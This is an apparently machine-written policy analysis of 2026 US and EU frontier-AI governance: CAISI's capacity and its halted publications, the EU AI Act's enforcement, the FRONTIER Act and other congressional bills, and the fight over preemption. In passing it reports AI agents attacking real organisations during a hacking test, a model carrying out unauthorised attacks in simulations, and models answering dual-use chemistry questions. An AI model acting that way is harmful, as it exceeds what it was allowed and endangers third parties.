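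Another option is to pay private evaluators. Companies now choose their own, but the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund them. A draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have CAISI license the organisations that audit frontier models. This would multiply the number of people doing the work, but CAISI would still need enough experts to recognise a bad evaluator.

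CAISI has already tried outsourcing on a small scale. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. The government chose the subject, and the company Scale AI built the test with CAISI and ran it on about 30 models. The best model answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Scale kept the questions private so developers couldn't train on them.

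The result is useful, but the first benchmark came 20 months after the partnership was announced. Scale also isn't neutral. It sells testing services to private companies, and Meta, which makes models that CAISI might want to test, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. The government should at least have its own staff check the questions and rerun some of the tests.

AI can do part of the work of testing more cheaply. CAISI has built a system that automatically searches for attacks on a model, keeping and improving those that work best. It also used language models to fill a simulated office network with thousands of realistic files, which would have taken people weeks. UK AISI has released a tool that saves computing time by stopping a test once the estimate is precise enough.

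Automation helps evaluators least with judgement. IFP notes that they must read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to tell whether it solved a problem properly or the question was faulty. A second model can read the reasoning first, but it may miss the same things as the model being tested, especially if one company made both. AISI's agents attacked real organisations during a hacking test, so governments should not assume that automated tests need less supervision.

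### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. On June 30 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, asking them to let publication resume "to the extent possible". His office published the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

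Budd, a member of the president's party, did not object to the NSA's new role in testing. He argued that published results help other researchers, and that CAISI had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. This was a shrewd argument to make to an administration that cares about beating China.

CAISI published again in July, releasing two reports on Chinese models. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and released it on July 17, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Its joint report with AISI on Kimi K3 followed on July 23. Officials may have relaxed the order after Budd's letter, or the order may never have covered foreign models.

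CAISI then seems to have stopped publishing its evaluations of models. In early December, the most recent one on NIST's news page was still the evaluation of Kimi K3. Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing. It has issued guidance since then, including a draft on how to measure the help that AI gives to novices, which is open for comment until February 22, 2027. The Associated Press's description of CAISI in November as no longer publishing its research is therefore a little too broad. The American public learned from a British agency that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

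The administration has been just as reluctant to release the rules for testing. It agreed in September to produce documents about its voluntary framework after a non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for them. It later withheld key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. Publishing them can help attackers and spoil test questions for later use, and developers may share more with an agency that promises confidentiality. Developers also have reason to fear both accurate and mistaken reports, because a bad result could affect their share price.

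These reasons justify withholding attack details, test questions and, for a time, news of unfixed flaws, but they don't justify withholding every evaluation of an American model. AISI has published critical findings about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and still gets early access to them. CAISI could publish a summary once the developer has had time to respond, and send the full version to officials with security clearances.

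### Whether officials listen to CAISI

CAISI had little influence on the June decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's models, according to Transformer. It reports that CAISI's director was briefed on what the models could do and that CAISI seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline. The outcome depended more on a struggle between people with access to the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Transformer also describes CAISI as peripheral to the delay of GPT-5.6, although CAISI evaluated that model.

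More money alone would not have changed this, because nobody in the government or the companies has to follow CAISI's advice or explain why they rejected it. A larger CAISI might have produced a better report on Fable 5's safeguards, but Bessent could still have ignored it.

The administration has responded by bringing CAISI closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Supporters think it could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry.

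Both could turn out to be right. Experts who work near decision-makers are more likely to be heard, and Britain has made good use of this by having AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advise the prime minister on AI. AISI publishes much of its work, so a minister who ignored a serious finding could expect questions about it. In Washington, by contrast, the officials who receive CAISI's results may also decide whether anyone else sees them.

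Obernolte's bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, which might help it recruit. It also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Some members of Congress have considered the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and long experience with national security. One of their reasons is that NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose job of promoting growth may conflict with safety. Wherever CAISI goes, it will still answer to a president who can dismiss its leaders. Requiring it to publish its findings would probably protect its independence more than moving it. Congress could require an unclassified summary of every evaluation within 60 days, for example, and have CAISI send the full report to the committees that oversee it. This would make findings harder to hide, though officials could still reject them.

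## Turning the measures into enforceable law

Most of what the US government did about frontier AI in 2026 depends on agreements that either side can end. Developers choose whether to submit models under Executive Order 14409, CAISI gets its access through voluntary agreements, and the audits that six companies promised in September have no legal force. A company could drop out of all three when a bad test result threatened an important launch. A president can also easily cancel an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's.

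Since the suspension of Fable 5, fear has also helped keep companies cooperative. But this works only while senior officials care about the risk, and they could use the same fear to obtain things unrelated to safety. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, on the left, to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

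### What a statute adds

A law keeps a developer's duties in place when the company's managers or the administration change, and it can make violations expensive. Under the main House bills, which allow fines of up to $1 million a day, a developer that sells a model for 60 days without publishing a required report could owe $60 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU maximum would be $600 million, while the $60 million fine would be about a day's revenue.

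A statute can bind the government too. No court ruled on the June export controls because the only known lawsuit ended when access returned. Congress could require officials to give written reasons and grant a quick hearing, so that a company could contest an order while it was still in force.

Funding is less certain, since Congress can authorise money for a testing body and then not provide it. A law also takes time to work. If Congress passed a bill on April 1, 2027 and gave officials 180 days to write the rules, they would finish at the end of September, and companies would then need time to comply. This schedule still fits within the two years that count as "now", but leaves little room for delay.

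### The European law so far

The EU's AI Act is the furthest along of the laws on frontier models. Since August 2, 2025, developers placing new general-purpose models on the European market have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires developers to evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

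The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into procedures. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to write a safety framework and to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and must show in some other way that it does. Leaving the procedures to a code is sensible because experts can revise it much faster than the European Parliament and the member states can amend a law.

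For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone under these provisions. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Four months of enforcement is too short for a contested case to conclude, so the Act can't yet be judged by its penalties.

The early evidence on incident reporting is discouraging. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The company has also not said whether it told the AI Office about the breach of the Australian health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. The duty applies to "serious incidents", which the Act ties to results such as death, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.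 A break-in that hurts nobody may therefore fall outside the duty, much as the Hugging Face hack fell outside California's. LawAI recommends interpreting the duty according to its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily. The Commission could do much of this through guidance, without amending the Act.

The Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, amended the EU AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). High-risk systems include those that employers use to screen job applicants. The amendment did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which include frontier models, or the Commission's powers over those models.

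### The bills in Congress

American legislators agree with the Europeans on much of the outline of frontier AI law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU's law and with voluntary frameworks, finds that the remaining disagreements are over definitions and scope, and warns that such details have often seriously obstructed legislation. The table shows how four federal proposals differ.

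| Proposal | Main duties | Enforcement | Effect on state law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors, whistleblower protection | Federal and state attorneys general; up to $1 million a day | Displaces laws on developing models for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Safety frameworks, incident reports, yearly audits; continuous outside assessment of the largest developers | A new Commerce under secretary and the attorneys general; up to $1 million per violation per day | Displaces laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Introduced on July 23 and sent to committee |
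| Senate draft, September | A duty to design products to prevent catastrophe | A power to block releases, with appeal to a federal court | Displaces state AI laws | No text published when reported |
| SAFE AI Act, November | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks | Civil penalties and an emergency power | States may go further | Outline; text to follow |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the first two. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year and let it pay experts more than the normal federal scale, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. Obernolte withdrew the same amount from his separate CAISI bill. The two sponsors then rewrote the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

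The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed provisions. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of that bill from Rep. Trahan's office sets out three tiers:

1. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical incidents.
2. A company with more than $50 million in revenue that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and undergo an independent audit every year.
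3. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a company must also retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO), which can see unredacted records at any time.

This is stronger than California's law in several ways. The spending test would catch a heavily funded start-up with modest revenue. According to the summary, unauthorised access to model weights would count as a critical incident even if nobody was hurt, so a company would have to report a theft by a foreign state. Officials would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so developers could no longer decide alone what to commit to.

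The bill's standard for acceptable risk is much weaker. An IVO must judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. That might mean weighing faster drug research against a small chance of an epidemic, and two honest IVOs could easily reach opposite conclusions. Since developers hire their own IVOs, they would have a reason to look for a lenient one. The bill tries to limit this through licensing and a yearly government report on the IVOs' independence.

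Another weakness is that the bill lets officials raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If more efficient training let a developer build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would probably have to change the law before officials could cover it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, points out that the bill also drops the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft. Employees could send a confidential report to the new under secretary, but the bill would not stop their employer from firing them for it.

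### An emergency power with limits

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The Secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

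Under these rules, Amazon's finding probably would not have justified suspending Fable 5, because the bill sets the bar for a catastrophic risk about as high as California's law does. Anthropic would at least have received a written explanation and a chance to answer it. The time limit alone would not have helped, because the controls lasted only 18 days. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model on these grounds, but an administration could still claim others, such as the danger that a foreign army would use the model.

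The Senate draft appears to go further, because the government could stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). John Thune, the Republican majority leader, negotiated the draft with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week, but Thune was still working on one in October.

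Two other Senate proposals would require approval before a model goes on sale. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems and keep them off the market until they met its safety criteria (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). Both senators were pressing for a vote in September (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants NIST to write standards and wants an independent audit to confirm that a model meets them before release (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

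Approval before release comes closest to the audits that experts rated highest, because a model that failed would stay off the market. It also requires a large staff, since a regulator with too few testers would either delay harmless models for months or approve dangerous ones after a superficial check. An emergency power needs fewer people, but officials have to notice the danger first. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, takes the emergency approach, and Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) mentions kill switches among the subjects of bills waiting in committee.

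### One national standard or a federal minimum

The most bitter dispute is over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. One side wants a single national standard, while the other wants a federal minimum that states may exceed.

President Trump first tried to restrain the states without Congress, through an executive order in December 2025. It told the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. States with those laws risked losing some broadband funding. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the government would have to persuade a judge that the law was invalid. Congress can displace state laws directly, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

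Supporters of a national standard say that fifty sets of rules would waste money and confuse everyone. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework must override state law to do any good. Rep. Obernolte's office likewise presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state laws. So far the patchwork for frontier models is small. California and New York use the same thresholds, and all three state laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. It could grow, since Illinois has added audits and California is considering a spending test. Even then, a company could usually satisfy every state by following the strictest rule, unless two states had conflicting requirements.

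Opponents don't want to give up working state laws for a weaker federal one. ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose the draft. Industry and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Charlie Bullock, in a commentary for LawAI, considered it the best federal framework so far but harmful on balance, because it would displace so many state laws.

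The sponsors responded by narrowing the clause. The FRONTIER Act would displace state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but not state laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. That was enough for the advocacy group Public Knowledge to back the bill, according to Rep. Trahan's office. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, also praised the bill but wants some changes, according to Capitol Releases.

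The July bill's preemption clause is narrower, but it may last longer. The June preemption would have expired after three years, and the summary of the July bill gives no expiry date. If the FRONTIER Act passed, Californians would lose little at first, since the federal duties are mostly stronger. The larger loss would come when a new danger appeared and the states could no longer act before Congress, as they have on almost everything so far. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the bill would displace state laws even though its own rules might not survive review.

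Legislators could reduce both risks by restoring the three-year limit and keeping state laws in force until the federal rules take effect. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors prefer not to displace stricter state laws at all. One of them, the Democrat Sara Jacobs, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Rep. Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards, and conservatives who distrust Washington have as much reason as Californians to want states to keep that power.

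### After the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). In an exit poll cited in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026), more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Some of them were probably thinking about electricity bills rather than AI agents escaping human control. Still, ignoring AI is now a bigger electoral risk for senators than polls suggested in the summer.

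The new majority can decide which bills get a vote, but it can't make law alone. Senator Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If all 100 senators vote, that means 67 votes, including at least 11 Republicans. Trump said in September that some regulation was necessary, but he has since wanted to leave AI as it is. Democrats are therefore in a better position to pass a strong bill than to get it signed or override a veto.

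They also disagree about what the bill should contain. John Hickenlooper wants independent evaluation and would consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without people directing them. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, proposes to require evaluation and make developers liable for the risks they create. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Among Republicans, Cruz and Thune have emphasised a national standard, while Hawley would require federal approval before a model is sold.

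Committees will also compete for control. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell had no part in Thune's negotiations. She is now in line to chair the Commerce Committee, so a bill written without her may have to start again. Ben Ray Luján called for a special Senate committee on AI in September (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026), and Hickenlooper repeated the idea in November. Van Hollen prefers a joint committee of both chambers. A new committee could coordinate the work, but setting it up would take time, and Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reports that Democrats want to move quickly. Hickok and Rotenberg are more worried about secrecy, and say Schumer made a serious mistake in 2023 by conducting much of the Senate's AI work behind closed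 doors.

The FRONTIER Act also faces a deadline. The present Congress ends in early January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then dies. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day, but it would have to go through the committees again, under new chairs.

### Common ground and remaining disputes

Both of Obernolte and Trahan's texts and the SAFE AI Act outline include published safety frameworks, incident reports and some kind of outside audit. Cantwell's framework also includes disclosure, incident reports and audits. These measures are the most likely to pass. State laws already impose many of them on the leading companies, so a federal version would add fairly little work, and OpenAI accepts them in its blueprint.

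A limited emergency power also has a good chance of becoming law, which is surprising for such an intrusive measure. It appears in the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act outline, and the Senate draft would go further by letting officials block releases. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, Anthropic's proposal would make the Commerce Department in effect the only agency able to stop a model. The events of June probably help to explain this. A company that has lost a product to a 90-minute deadline may well prefer a power that requires written reasons and involves a judge. Trump might like it less because the FRONTIER Act would stop him from using other powers to restrict a model on the same grounds.

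Legislators still disagree about who should do the testing. Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts, while Cruz has spoken of "independent judges". The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on OpenAI's blueprint, notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This argument is persuasive if Congress pays for the testers. Liability and approval before release divide legislators further, and both would be hard to get past a reluctant president.

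The two sides are most likely to bargain over preemption, because each has something the other wants. Republicans and the companies could accept stronger federal duties in return for a single national standard. If negotiations fail, the state laws remain in place. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, Illinois will require audits a year later, and California may add to its own rules in the meantime. Supporters of a national standard therefore need a federal bill more than its opponents do, and will probably have to offer more in 2027 than they did in June.
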